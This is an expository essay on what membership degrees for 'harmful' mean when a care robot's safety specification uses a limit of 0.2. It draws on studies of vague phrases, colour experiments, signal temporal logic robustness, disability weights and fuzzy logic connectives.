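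### Stability within a person

Each person's degrees were fairly stable between sessions. The mean correlation between a person's degrees in the two sessions was 0.86 under the difference model and 0.75 under the ratio model. Direct ratings and rankings also had mean correlations of 0.86, a coincidence that surprised the researchers. They took the better fit in the second session as a sign that people were making fewer mistakes, and used only that session for their later comparisons.

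A high correlation does not guarantee that a degree stays on the same side of a threshold. Suppose someone judges the care robot's outcomes on Monday and gives the first team's list: 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36 and 1. On Wednesday the same person gives 0.1, 0.136, 0.244, 0.424 and 1. Each of Wednesday's degrees is 0.1 plus 0.9 times Monday's, so the correlation is 1. But the degree for a bump has risen from 0.16 to 0.244, which takes it above the limit of 0.2. If the scale is only an interval scale, the two lists contain the same information, so the person has not changed their mind, but the limit of 0.2 has changed its meaning.

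Norwich and Türkşen checked consistency by having people also do the rating task in reverse. In the experiment with the wooden figure, the pointer started at a random position, and the person adjusted the figure's height to match. People also did both tasks for "pleasing", using a model house whose dimensions they could change. Each person judged each item at least nine times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They reported that the two directions appeared to give the same membership function for every person. They had not yet confirmed this with a statistical test, and Rapoport and colleagues point out that Norwich and Türkşen published no detailed comparison.

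Even a perfect match between the two tasks would not show whether the scale is evenly spaced. Someone who always places figures of middling height too far to the right will choose the same middling height when the pointer starts at one of those positions. The tasks agree because the person uses the line consistently, which is possible even if its spacing is uneven. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay also warn that, in reverse rating, the researcher has to present the degrees in a way that keeps people from remembering their earlier answers.

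### Disagreement between people

Judgments varied far more between people than within the same person. Rapoport and colleagues drew two membership functions for each person and phrase, one from direct rating and one from pair comparison, and sorted them by shape, ignoring one small reversal in each. Of the 40 functions for "possible", 22 had a single peak, 6 rose steadily, 3 fell steadily and 9 had no sensible shape. So for some people a 77% chance was the best example of "possible" they were shown, while for others it was among the worst.

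People also disagreed about "likely", "probable" and their opposites. Of the 80 functions for these four words, 35 rose or fell steadily and 41 had a peak. Someone whose function for "likely" rises steadily thinks the word describes a 95% chance better than a 77% chance. Someone whose function has a peak may think the reverse, perhaps because they would call 95% "almost certain". Two people who differ in this way disagree about the order of the cases, which the two care robot teams do not, so no change of scale can reconcile them.

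More sessions would not remove this disagreement, because Wallsten and colleagues also found that individual differences were large but stable, with each person repeating their own pattern. Averaging reduces random errors, but the average of a rising function and a falling one can be flat, which describes neither person. Rapoport and colleagues conclude that averaging over people would have been meaningless. They add that the differences should trouble anyone who wants to give such a phrase a single meaning in an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning.

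"Harmful" may divide people less, because a more serious injury is seldom a worse example of harm. But some people might find "harmful" an odd word for a death, as "possible" is an odd word for a near certainty, and give a death a lower degree than a fracture. Designers could ask people to ignore that a stronger word is available, but they would still have to check that people had done so.

The way people are asked for membership degrees can affect whose meaning the degrees represent. In *Membership Functions I*, Chameau and Santamarina (1987) compared point estimation, pairwise comparison, interval estimation and exemplification, using questionnaire answers from 22 professors and graduate students on technical and nontechnical topics. In interval estimation, people give a range, such as the ages at which they would call someone young. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay consider this method especially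 suitable for a group's shared membership function. In exemplification, a person gives degrees for a series of cases, usually evenly spaced. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay expect the results to vary a great deal between people, because each person answers only once, and recommend the method mainly for people who already know something about fuzzy sets.

The same questionnaires gave another reason to be careful with degrees in the middle of the scale. In *Membership Functions II*, Santamarina and Chameau (1987) found that the difficulty of a question, the imprecision of the answers and the shape of the membership function were clearly related. Someone who gives an unfamiliar injury a degree of 0.5 may mean that it is a borderline case of harm or may have found it hard to judge, and a proof that uses the 0.5 will be the same either way.

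### Direct ratings and the limit of 0.2

Direct rating and pair comparison usually gave functions of the same shape for a given person and phrase, but rarely gave the same degrees. Rapoport and colleagues set the maximum of every function to 1 before comparing them. They counted one function as higher than the other if its degree was larger for at least five of the six chances, allowing a tie only where both degrees were 1.

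| Phrases | Direct rating higher | Pair comparison higher | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| "probable", "improbable" | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| "likely", "unlikely" | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| with "rather" | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| with "very" | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 52 | 11 | 37 |

(The text of the paper gives 12 cases in which pair comparison was higher. The table's 11 must be right, because the three totals have to add up to 100.)

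If harm degrees behave the same way, fewer outcomes will fall below 0.2 under direct rating than under pair comparison. Suppose pair comparison gives the first team's list, and direct ratings by the same people are 0, 0.12, 0.28, 0.45 and 1. A robot that sometimes bumps people but does nothing worse meets the limit on the pair-comparison degrees and breaks it on the direct ratings. When no direct rating is lower than the corresponding pair-comparison degree, any robot that meets the limit on the direct ratings also meets it on the pair-comparison degrees, but the reverse is not always true. Direct ratings are therefore the more cautious choice, though designers who want an easier proof have a reason to avoid them.

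But the comparison depends on an assumption about scale. Pair comparisons give only an interval scale, and setting the maximum to 1 does not completely fix that scale, because one can still replace every degree μ with 1 − a(1 − μ) for any positive a. With a = 0.9, this is the change from Monday's list to Wednesday's, which raises every degree below 1. A direct rating that was higher than the pair-comparison degree might then be lower. Rapoport and colleagues assumed that for each person the functions from both methods shared the same zero and unit. They called this assumption untestable and defended it by arguing that the results made sense.

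The care robot's designers may be in a better position. If people regard no contact as clearly harmless and a fracture as clearly harmful, both methods should give these outcomes degrees of 0 and 1. If one method then gave a bump a degree of 0.16 and the other gave it 0.28, there would be a real conflict between them.

To find out which method was more accurate, Rapoport and colleagues compared both with the rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.88 for pair comparison and 0.82 for direct rating, and pair comparison was closer to the ranking for 15 of the 20 people. In the 33 cases where the two methods had ordered the six chances most differently, pair comparison was closer to the ranking in 24 and direct rating in 7, with 2 ties.

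This supports pair comparison as a guide to order, although ranking is itself a kind of comparison and may favour the method that resembles it. It is weaker evidence about the height of the degrees, because a ranking doesn't show whether a bump should be at 0.16 or 0.28. Rapoport and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the methods. The meaning of a phrase might change with the way one asks about it, or it might stay much the same while direct rating distorts it, because people have to match each impression to an inner scale of numbers, which makes their answers more alike. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, but they find the second more sensible. They also think the quicker method will often be good enough in practice. That seems right for many uses, but it is less reassuring when a degree lies near a limit.

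### "Very" and the square of a degree

Zadeh once suggested that "very" squares a membership degree, so something tall to degree 0.6 is very tall to degree 0.36. The first care robot team's degrees are the squares of the second team's, so if the second team's are right for "harmful", then by Zadeh's rule the first team's are right for "very harmful". The difference could just be that the first team understands "harmful" in a more demanding sense.

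Rapoport and colleagues tested a general form of the rule, in which "very" raises the degree to some power greater than 1. The power lowers the degrees in the middle and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so the gap between "likely" and "very likely" should be widest somewhere in between. They expected a constant gap under a rival theory, in which "very" shifts the whole function along the range of chances. Of the ten people whose function for the plain word only rose or only fell, seven fitted the power rule and three fitted neither theory. Because the test was based on the shape of the gap, it does not distinguish squaring from other powers.

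The rule fails for people whose function for the plain word has a peak. Raising degrees to a power never changes their order, so the peak should remain when "very" is added. But it usually disappeared, and 36 of the 40 functions for phrases with "very" either only rose or only fell. "Rather" had no consistent effect. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that it weakens a phrase for some people and strengthens it for others, and they advise against using it in applied systems. For the same reason, a robot's specification should probably avoid terms like "rather harmful".

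### Language models as graders

Developers also use language models to grade text for harmfulness or quality. The experiments above involved only people, so they do not establish what kind of scale a model's scores are on. Researchers could adapt the same designs to test models, though some difficulties are easy to foresee.

A score from a model is a direct rating, often on a coarse scale. Suppose the care robot's designers describe an outcome and ask for a whole number from 0 to 10, then divide by 10. The scale has no place for 0.16, so a model whose other answers matched the first team's list would have to give a bump either 1 or 2. The limit "below 0.2" admits the first answer and excludes the second. (The arrow in the experiment on probability phrases had 200 possible positions.)

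Repeating the same question is a poor test of a model's stability. If the designers switch off random sampling, the same prompt should produce the same score each time, so a perfect correlation between two runs would mean very little. Rewording the question or changing the order in which the model grades outcomes is more informative. Even then, a correlation would not show whether any scores had crossed the limit, as the bump's did between Monday and Wednesday, so the designers should also count how many outcomes cross it.

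To test whether the scores are evenly spaced, the designers could ask the model to compare the gaps between outcomes. Five outcomes require 45 comparisons, which would tire a person but would be easy to run with a model. Asking each question in a separate conversation would keep earlier answers from influencing later ones. The designers could then check the answers against the axioms, for example by presenting the same two gaps in the opposite order and seeing whether the model picks the same one as larger. If the answers pass, the differences between the model's direct scores should match them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for a startle, a bump and a bruise would not match if the model rated the second gap much larger than the first.

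Agreement between two models is harder to interpret than agreement between two strangers, because the models may have been trained on much of the same text. A model could also pass every test of consistency and still use "harmful" differently from the person whom the robot helps out of bed. To find out, the designers have to compare the model's answers with people's. They should start with each person's answers separately, before using an average, because individuals differed so much over even an ordinary word like "likely".

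## Degrees with a built-in unit: shares, distances and trade-offs

If a bump is rated 0.16, the rating only ranks it against other cases unless judgements about gaps or ratios support a stronger reading. Researchers can avoid some of the work of justifying a stronger reading by using a number they get from counting or measuring. In research on vague words, a degree can be the share of a word's acceptable boundaries that include a given case. Engineers use the distance to a limit to express how safely a machine meets a requirement, and health economists use a number from 0 to 1 to express how much health a condition takes away. Only the share is a membership degree, though all three numbers can have the same value, such as 0.2.

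### Shares of sharpenings

A sharpening is one acceptable way of drawing an exact boundary for a vague word. In 1995 the semanticists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee proposed that a case's membership degree is the proportion of sharpenings that include it. Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues illustrate this with adulthood in *Measuring Graded Membership* (2017). Every sharpening must include the clear adults, exclude the clear non-adults, and respect the order of the people in between. If Bob is more adult than Alma, for example, no sharpening may include Alma and leave Bob out. If 60% of the sharpenings include Alma and 80% include Bob, their degrees are 0.6 and 0.8.

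On this definition, a harm degree of 0.2 means that the outcome is harmful on one sharpening in five. The scale is absolute, because replacing 0.2 with its square root, about 0.45, would misstate that share. Clearly harmful outcomes get 1 and clearly harmless ones get 0, so the endpoints don't require a convention either.

But someone has to decide what to count. The care robot's five outcomes have a fixed order, with no contact clearly harmless and a fracture clearly harmful, so there are four places to draw the boundary. The table shows three ways of weighting those places.

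| Outcomes the sharpening calls harmful | Equal weights | Weights that give the first list | Weights that give the second list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle, bump, bruise, fracture | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Bump, bruise, fracture | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Bruise, fracture | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Fracture | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

An outcome's degree is the total weight of the sharpenings that classify it as harmful. With equal weights, the degrees are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The designers could already get these by counting how many outcomes each one outranks, so equal weights add nothing to the ranking. These degrees also depend on which outcomes are listed. If the designers add a graze between bump and bruise, there are five sharpenings, and the degree of a bump falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The other two columns reproduce the two teams' lists of degrees exactly, and suitable weights would reproduce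 any list that preserves the ranking, so the weights determine everything about the degrees except their order.

Some words have infinitely many sharpenings, so Kamp and Partee replaced the count with a measure, a function that gives a size to each set of sharpenings. They admitted that their definition was still incomplete, because more than one measure met their conditions and it was far from clear how to choose among them.

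Even with agreed weights, a share doesn't measure severity. A paper cut may be harmful on nearly every sharpening. Frightening someone so badly that they refuse to leave their bed for a month might be harmful on only a few, because some uses of "harmful" cover only bodily injury. The fright is much worse, but its degree is lower. A share also doesn't distinguish between clear cases, which all have degree 1. *The logic of the typicality judgments* (Sassoon 2019) objects that a proportion of this kind cannot represent typicality, since people find some examples more typical than others even when a word has a sharp boundary. That is a good objection to treating the share as a measure of typicality, but it doesn't apply to membership, because an atypical bird such as an ostrich is still completely a bird.

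### Weights from a space of similarities

Decock and Douven (2014), in *What is Graded Membership?*, use geometry to fill the gap in Kamp and Partee's definition. They start with a conceptual space, in which each point is a possible item and the distance between two points is how dissimilar the items are. Researchers usually build such a space from people's similarity ratings. Each concept has a region of typical points, because many shades of blue, for example, are equally good examples of blue. Someone who selects one typical point for every concept can assign each remaining point to the concept whose selected point is nearest. This divides the space sharply, so it is a sharpening. An item's degree of membership in a concept is the share of all possible selections that assign the item to that concept.

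Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy Concept Combination*, illustrates the count with four concepts that have two typical points each. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to pick one point per concept, each of which divides the space among the concepts. One item falls on a given concept's side in 8 of the 16 divisions, so its degree is 1/2, and another does in 4, so its degree is 1/4. When the typical regions contain infinitely many points, volume replaces counting.

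The geometry determines the weights, but the resulting degree is only as reliable as the distances. Suppose "harmful" depended only on the force of a contact, with 10 and 20 newtons as the typical harmless contacts and 60 and 80 newtons as the typical harmful ones. Each pair of one harmless and one harmful contact gives a boundary halfway between them, so there are four boundaries. If distance is the difference in newtons, the boundaries are at 35, 40, 45 and 50 newtons. A contact of 38 newtons is past one of the four, so its degree is 0.25. But people may perceive forces by ratio, so that 10 and 20 newtons seem as far apart as 40 and 80. The boundaries are then at about 24, 28, 35 and 40 newtons, and the same contact has degree 0.75. An absolute scale for the share thus depends on evidence about which gaps in similarity are equal, much as an interval scale depends on evidence about gaps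 in membership.

### The colour experiments

Douven and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether Decock and Douven's definition predicts how people apply "blue" and "green". Colour is a good subject for this test because a suitable space already exists. They used CIELUV, which colour scientists designed so that equal distances correspond roughly to differences that look equal on a screen.

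The first experiment roughly located the typical shades. Its 252 participants, after exclusions, viewed slices through the range of colours that a screen can show. Each person clicked on any typically blue spot in 25 slices, then on any typically green spot in another 25, or did green first. This produced 7,778 clicks. For each colour, the researchers found the click with the smallest average distance to the others and kept the half of the clicks nearest to it.

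In the second experiment, 290 people chose the most typical shades from grids of coloured discs, which showed 144 of the remaining shades for each colour. They also saw patches from two of three series and had to call each patch either blue or green. Each series had 14 patches and ran in a straight line through the space from a clear blue to a clear green.

To predict the degrees, the researchers drew 1,000 points from the typical blue region and 1,000 from the typical green region. Each of the million blue-green pairs gives a boundary halfway between its two points, and a patch's predicted degree of blueness is the share of these boundaries that put it on the blue side. The observed degree was the share of participants who called the patch blue.

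The observed degree is therefore a share of speakers rather than a share of sharpenings. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) also measures membership by the probability that people accept an item as a member of a category. In data on 482 items from 17 categories, this probability rose along an S-shaped curve as items became more typical. If harm degrees are shares of speakers, a degree of 0.2 means that one speaker in five calls the outcome harmful. Counting each speaker once is an obvious way to weight them, but the degree depends on whom the designers ask, because nurses may use "harmful" differently from engineers.

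The two kinds of share agreed fairly well in the colour experiment. In the table below, the halfway patch is the position in a series where the degree of blueness falls to 0.5. The typical error is the root mean square difference between predicted and observed degrees, calculated from the sums of squares in the paper.

| Series | Halfway patch, predicted | Halfway patch, observed | Typical error |
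|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 9.67 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 11.82 | 10.79 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7.38 | 8.30 | 0.16 |

This is a good result for a theory with no adjustable parameters. The errors are still large enough to matter for a limit of 0.2, especially since they are averages that include many clear patches, where the predicted and observed degrees are both close to 0 or 1. In series 3, the predicted degrees also fell about twice as steeply as the observed ones at the halfway patch.

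Douven and colleagues put particular weight on the finding that the predictions for each series were closer to the observations for that series than to the observations for either of the others, even though series 1 and 2 lie close together in the space. The reverse comparison is less favourable, because the observations for series 2 were closer to the predictions for series 1 (with a sum of squared differences of 0.12) than to the predictions for series 2 (0.29). The theory probably distinguishes neighbouring series less reliably than the paper suggests.

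In the third experiment, 254 people judged the same patches in four ways. One repeated the choice between blue and green, and its results again matched the predictions fairly well. The other three used a slider to rate where the patch lay between green and blue, how blue it was, or how green it was. The slider answers gave flatter curves and mostly fitted the predictions less well.

Douven and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People tend to avoid the ends of a slider, so even clear blues get less than the highest rating. The predictions also came from a forced choice, because every boundary put a patch on either the blue or the green side, with no room for turquoise. Finally, a consistent person who must choose between two words will switch from blue to green only once, so the smooth curve in the choice data comes from different people switching at different patches.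 A slider also records gradual change within each person. The experiments may therefore support the definition better as an account of how speakers divide over a word than as an account of the degree one person has in mind.

The choice of typical regions made little difference, since four cutoffs for what counted as typical gave nearly the same predictions. How to weight the boundaries is less certain. Douven and colleagues counted them all equally, but they suggest that weights based on the distance between the two picks might improve the fit, though this would add parameters.

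The method has also worked for shapes. Douven reports a later study in which researchers built their own space from more than 1,000 people's ratings of how similar 49 container shapes were. They used it to predict how far about 500 other people would judge the shapes to be bowls or vases, and the predictions were close. The care robot's designers could try the same with descriptions of outcomes, though similarity between a fright and a bruise seems harder to judge than similarity between two bowls.

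### Distances to a limit

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or position. A requirement is either true or false of a signal, which is the record of such a quantity's values. The requirement's robustness is a number that shows how far the signal is from changing whether the requirement is true. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual definition, in which a basic requirement has the form h(x) > 0 and its robustness at a given moment is the value of h. "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

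Suppose the care robot's lifting arm must always stay more than 0.3 metres from the person's head. If d is the clearance in metres, then h is d − 0.3. During one lift, sensors measure clearances of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8 metres. The margins are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 metres, so the robustness of the requirement is the smallest of these, 0.2 metres. If the smallest clearance had been 0.25 metres, the robustness would have been −0.05 metres, with the negative sign marking a violation.

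Here 0.2 means that every clearance could have been smaller by any amount up to 20 centimetres without breaking the requirement. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes robustness as how much noise one can add to a signal before the verdict changes. If the sensors are accurate to within 5 centimetres, measurement error alone cannot have hidden a violation at the moments they recorded. This is a ratio scale, because the limit fixes the zero and we can choose only the unit. Larger numbers are better, so a safety proof would need a lower bound on robustness, rather than the upper bound it needs on harm degree.

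The number has a similar meaning for more complicated requirements. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) consider a signal that has to settle after a disturbance. Within 10 time units it must enter a band of 0.5 either side of some constant level and stay there for 8 units. In their example, the steadiest stretch of 8 units has values from 1.75 to 3. The best centre for the band is 2.375, which is 0.625 from both extremes, so the robustness is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Lowering the peak and raising the troughs by 0.125 would be just enough to meet the requirement.

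*Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that the calculated margin can be smaller than the true distance to the other verdict, because calculating the exact distance would not be feasible. For example, every clearance satisfies the requirement "more than 0.5 metres or less than 0.6 metres", but at 0.55 metres the rule for "or" gives a robustness of only 0.05 metres. The error is on the safe side, since the signal can always withstand at least the calculated margin.

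Engineers sometimes convert margins to a common range, partly because a single requirement may combine metres with other units. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) first rescales every signal to run from −1 to 1. It then defines the robustness of a basic requirement as half the difference between the rescaled signal and the rescaled limit. If the care robot's clearance can range from 0 to 2 metres, a margin of 0.2 metres becomes 0.1. If it can range up to 4 metres, the same margin becomes 0.05. Converting the number back to metres requires knowing the range and multiplying by it.

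Squashing margins into the range from 0 to 1 with a curve loses more. The logistic curve, a common choice, converts a margin of m metres to 1/(1 + e^(−m/k)), where the designers choose the distance k. With k at 0.1 metres, margins of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres become 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Equal steps in distance no longer produce equal steps in the result, and the boundary between satisfaction and violation has moved from 0 to 0.5. With k at 1 metre, a margin of 0.2 metres becomes 0.55 instead of 0.88. Readers can recover the margins if they know the curve and k. Otherwise, they can rely only on the order of the results.

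Robustness also leaves out much of what "harmful" covers. It requires an exact limit, so somebody has to choose the 0.3 metres first, a kind of choice that a membership function was meant to postpone. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, interpret the size of a negative value as the severity of the violation. That is reasonable if severity means distance past the limit, but it is a poor guide to injury. An arm that comes within 0.2 metres of the head violates the requirement by 0.1 metres without touching anyone. Once the arm makes contact, the clearance is 0 and the robustness is −0.3 metres, whether the result is a light touch or a fracture. Mehdipour and colleagues criticise the usual definition for depending only on the most critical moment, so that a lift with one brief close approach gets the same score as a lift that stays equally close throughout.

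### Trade-offs between health and time

Health economists often have to compare very different conditions, for instance when a government can pay for either hearing aids or vaccines. Their common measure is the disability-adjusted life year, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. An early death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. A non-fatal condition counts as its duration multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state equivalent to death (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, *Review of disability weight studies*, 2014). Five years with a condition of weight 0.2 therefore count the same as one lost year of healthy life.

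Few people could name such a weight directly, so surveys ask them to compare health states instead. *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015* reports that people surveyed for the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide estimate of the health lost to diseases and injuries, were asked which of two hypothetical individuals in different states of health was healthier. The European study *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* used such comparisons for 255 health states in surveys in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden.

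Researchers turn these choices into numbers with probit regression. The model assumes that each health state has a typical value and that people's impressions scatter around it in a bell curve. The more often people prefer one state to another, the further apart the two states' values must be. An even split between people means a gap of zero, a 69 to 31 split means half a unit, and an 84 to 16 split means one unit. The resulting scale has no natural zero, and its unit is an amount of disagreement. But nearly everyone would say that a person who has lost one finger is healthier than a person who has lost two, so the model makes that gap large, although the difference in health may be small.

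The researchers then have to anchor the values to the range from 0 to 1. One method uses population health equivalence questions, which ask people to compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents more cases of a lasting condition. If people judge preventing 5,000 cases to be as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the weight of the condition is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) instead included "full health" and "being dead" among the states that people compared, which supplies both ends of the scale.

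*Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* anchored its weights to existing ones by fitting a flexible curve between its probit results and the logits of the Global Burden of Disease weights for 2013. The logit of a weight w is ln(w/(1 − w)), so even a straight line would not have turned equal steps in the probit results into equal steps in weight. For example, three states one logit apart could have weights of 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40. The spacing of the Dutch weights therefore comes partly from the earlier study, not from the Dutch comparisons alone.

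If the anchoring works, the loss of health is on a ratio scale whose unit is the loss from a state equivalent to death. The 2013 Global Burden of Disease weight for blindness is 0.187, so a year of blindness counts as a loss of about 68 days of healthy life, and ten years of blindness count the same as 8.13 years in full health. Some surveys measure such trades more directly. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* calculates the loss as 1 minus the respondent's answer in years divided by ten, so an answer of eight years gives 0.2. The Global Burden of Disease respondents instead judged who was healthier, and the trade between years follows from how economists use the weights.

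The question that researchers ask can change a weight considerably. Earlier versions of the Global Burden of Disease study put blindness at about 0.6, using trade-offs made by small panels of health professionals. The weight has since dropped, probably partly because the study switched to asking the public who is healthier. A blind person may be healthy in other respects and still find daily life much harder.

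The main objection to disability weights is that they make additional years of life count for less when the person has a disability. Suppose an operation would give either a sighted person or a blind person ten more years of life. It would save ten healthy years for the sighted person but only 8.13 for the blind person, because each of the blind person's additional years carries a loss of 0.187. An agency that spends its money where it saves the most healthy years would treat the sighted person first. Defenders reply that the weights measure loss of health, not the value of anyone's life. This reply is fair when the weights only describe how much illness a country has, but much weaker when an agency uses them to decide whom to treat. Critics add that most survey respondents do not have the conditions they judge, and that people with a disability often rate their own lives higher than outsiders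 expect.

Neither care robot team's list could be a list of disability weights, because a weight of 1 for a fracture would make living with one equivalent to death. If the designers replaced their harm degrees with disability weights, the limit of 0.2 would permit a robot that blinds people. Blinding someone is a clear case of harm and has harm degree 1, but blindness has a disability weight of 0.187. That weight is the same whether the blindness lasts an hour or forty years, so the designers would need a separate limit on duration.

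## What "and", "or" and "not" demand of the scale

A limit on "harmful" alone is rarely a complete specification. The care robot's designers might accept a fright that nobody could have prevented and forbid only outcomes that are both harmful and avoidable. A proof about "harmful and avoidable" needs a single degree for the whole phrase, so the designers must choose a connective, a function that computes that degree from the degrees of "harmful" and "avoidable". There are many connectives, and most make sense only if the degrees contain more information than their order.

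### Three families of connectives

In a 1965 paper, Zadeh suggested taking the smaller of two degrees for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the degree for "not". He also mentioned the product as another candidate for "and". Three families of rules are now standard. In the table, a and b are the degrees of the two parts, and the last two columns apply each rule to a bruise with degree 0.6 in "harm" and 0.8 in "avoidable".

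| Family | a and b | a or b | Bruise, "and" | Bruise, "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 0.4 | 1 |

In each row, "or" is the dual of "and". It subtracts both degrees from 1, combines the results with "and", and subtracts the answer from 1. For the product family, that gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92.

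All three rules for "and" are triangular norms, which *Triangular norms. Position paper I* (Klement, Mesiar and Pap, 2004) defines by four conditions. The order of the parts doesn't affect the result, and neither does their grouping. Raising one degree never lowers the result, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. Uncountably many functions meet these conditions, and none of them exceeds the smaller of the two degrees it combines. So whichever function the designers pick, a bruise is "harmful and avoidable" to degree 0.6 at most.

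Each family breaks some law of ordinary logic. "Harmful and not harmful" should be completely false, but for the bruise it has degree 0.4 under the minimum and 0.24 under the product. The Łukasiewicz rule gives 0, but it also gives "harmful and harmful" a degree of 0.2, although repeating a word should not change the degree. The minimum is the only triangular norm under which repetition never changes the degree. Klement and colleagues note that no combination of such connectives keeps all the laws of two-valued logic.

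Laws about "and" don't help much to choose between the product and the Łukasiewicz rule. In *Varieties of algebras that arise in fuzzy set theory*, Bezhanishvili, Gehrke and colleagues (2005) show that the two rules satisfy exactly the same equations built only from "and", the minimum, the maximum, 0 and 1. The two rules still require different things of the scale.

### Combining before and after rescaling

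Let φ be a strictly increasing function from the interval [0, 1] onto itself, such as the square or the square root. A connective commutes with φ if combining two degrees and then applying φ gives the same answer as applying φ to both degrees and then combining them. If the answers differ, two teams whose numbers differ only by φ will disagree about the compound phrase. When φ is an admissible transformation, they will disagree even though their measurements contain the same information.

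The second care robot team gives a bruise a degree of 0.6, and the first team gives it the square of that, 0.36. Suppose the first team's degree for "avoidable" is also the square of the second team's, 0.64 instead of 0.8.

| Rule | Second team's result | Its square | First team's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Product | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
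| a + b − ab | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Łukasiewicz "and" | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz "or" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the minimum, maximum or product, the teams stay in step. With the Łukasiewicz "and", the second team counts a bruise as a partial case of "harmful and avoidable", and the first team says the phrase doesn't apply at all. (The agreement on the Łukasiewicz "or" is luck. With degrees of 0.4 and 0.5 the second team would get 0.9, whose square is 0.81, while the first team would get 0.41.)

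Every φ preserves the minimum and maximum, because an increasing function never changes which of two degrees is smaller. Klement and colleagues state in *Triangular norms. Position paper II* that the only other triangular norm with this property is the drastic product, which gives 0 unless one of the parts has degree 1. That rule would give the bruise 0 on either list, so in practice a team with a purely ordinal scale can use only the minimum for "and".

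For the product to survive, φ(ab) must equal φ(a)φ(b) for all degrees a and b. Every power φ(x) = x^r with r > 0 passes, since (ab)^r = a^r b^r. No other function does, because the value at 1/2 determines all the rest:

- Let φ(1/2) = c, and choose r so that c = (1/2)^r.
- Since 1/4 is 1/2 times 1/2, φ(1/4) must be c². Likewise φ(1/8) must be c³, and so on.
- The square root of 1/2, multiplied by itself, gives 1/2, so its new value must be the square root of c. Other roots work the same way.
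- So φ agrees with x^r at every fractional power of 1/2. These points lie as close together as one likes, which leaves an increasing function no freedom between them.

The Łukasiewicz rule is easier to follow in terms of shortfalls, where a degree's shortfall is its distance below 1. The rule adds the shortfalls and stops at 1. For the bruise, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves a degree of 0.4. If φ preserves the rule, the rescaled shortfalls must add up to the rescaled total whenever the total is below 1, because the stop has no effect there, and by continuity also when the total is exactly 1. Five shortfalls of 0.2 add up to 1, so after rescaling they are still equal and still add up to 1, which means each is still 0.2. The same argument works for any number of equal shortfalls, so φ leaves every fraction unchanged, and by continuity every other number too, which makes φ the identity. Esteva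 and Godo use the same two steps in *De Morgan Triples Revisited*, first the fractions and then continuity.

All this assumes that the same φ applies to "harmful" and to "avoidable". Even the minimum needs that assumption. Suppose a bruise has degree 0.5 in "avoidable" for both teams, but its degree in "harmful" is 0.36 for the first team and 0.6 for the second. The minimum is then the harm degree for the first team and the degree for "avoidable" for the second. So to use the minimum, people must be able to say whether a bruise is more clearly harmful or more clearly avoidable, and ranking outcomes by how harmful they are doesn't settle that.

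### "Not" and the midpoint

In fuzzy logic, "a bruise is more harmful than not" means that the harm degree of a bruise exceeds its degree of "not harmful", which happens only when the harm degree is above 0.5. The claim is false on the first team's list, where the two degrees are 0.36 and 0.64, and true on the second team's list, where they are 0.6 and 0.4. A ranking can't establish the claim, because it doesn't determine which outcomes lie above 0.5.

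The rule 1 − x for "not" still holds after rescaling by φ only if φ(1 − x) = 1 − φ(x). This keeps 0.5 fixed and means that the lower half of φ, which can otherwise have any increasing shape, determines the upper half. Using "not" together with the minimum and maximum therefore requires more than an ordinal scale. People must be able to recognise a case that is harmful to exactly the degree that it is not harmful, and to match each case below that midpoint with one that is as clearly harmful as the first is clearly not.

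The designers could avoid this with the Gödel negation, which gives "not harmful" degree 1 if the harm degree is 0 and degree 0 otherwise. Every φ preserves this negation, but a startle with harm degree 0.04 would then have a "not harmful" degree of 0, and so count as more harmful than not.

The first team could also keep its list and change its formula for "not". If it used (1 − √x)² instead of 1 − x, a bruise would be "not harmful" to degree 0.16, and the teams would agree that the bruise is more harmful than not. This formula is the second team's 1 − x translated into the first team's numbers, and applying it twice returns the original degree, as ordinary double negation should. So nobody can judge a formula for "not" without knowing which list of degrees it is meant for.

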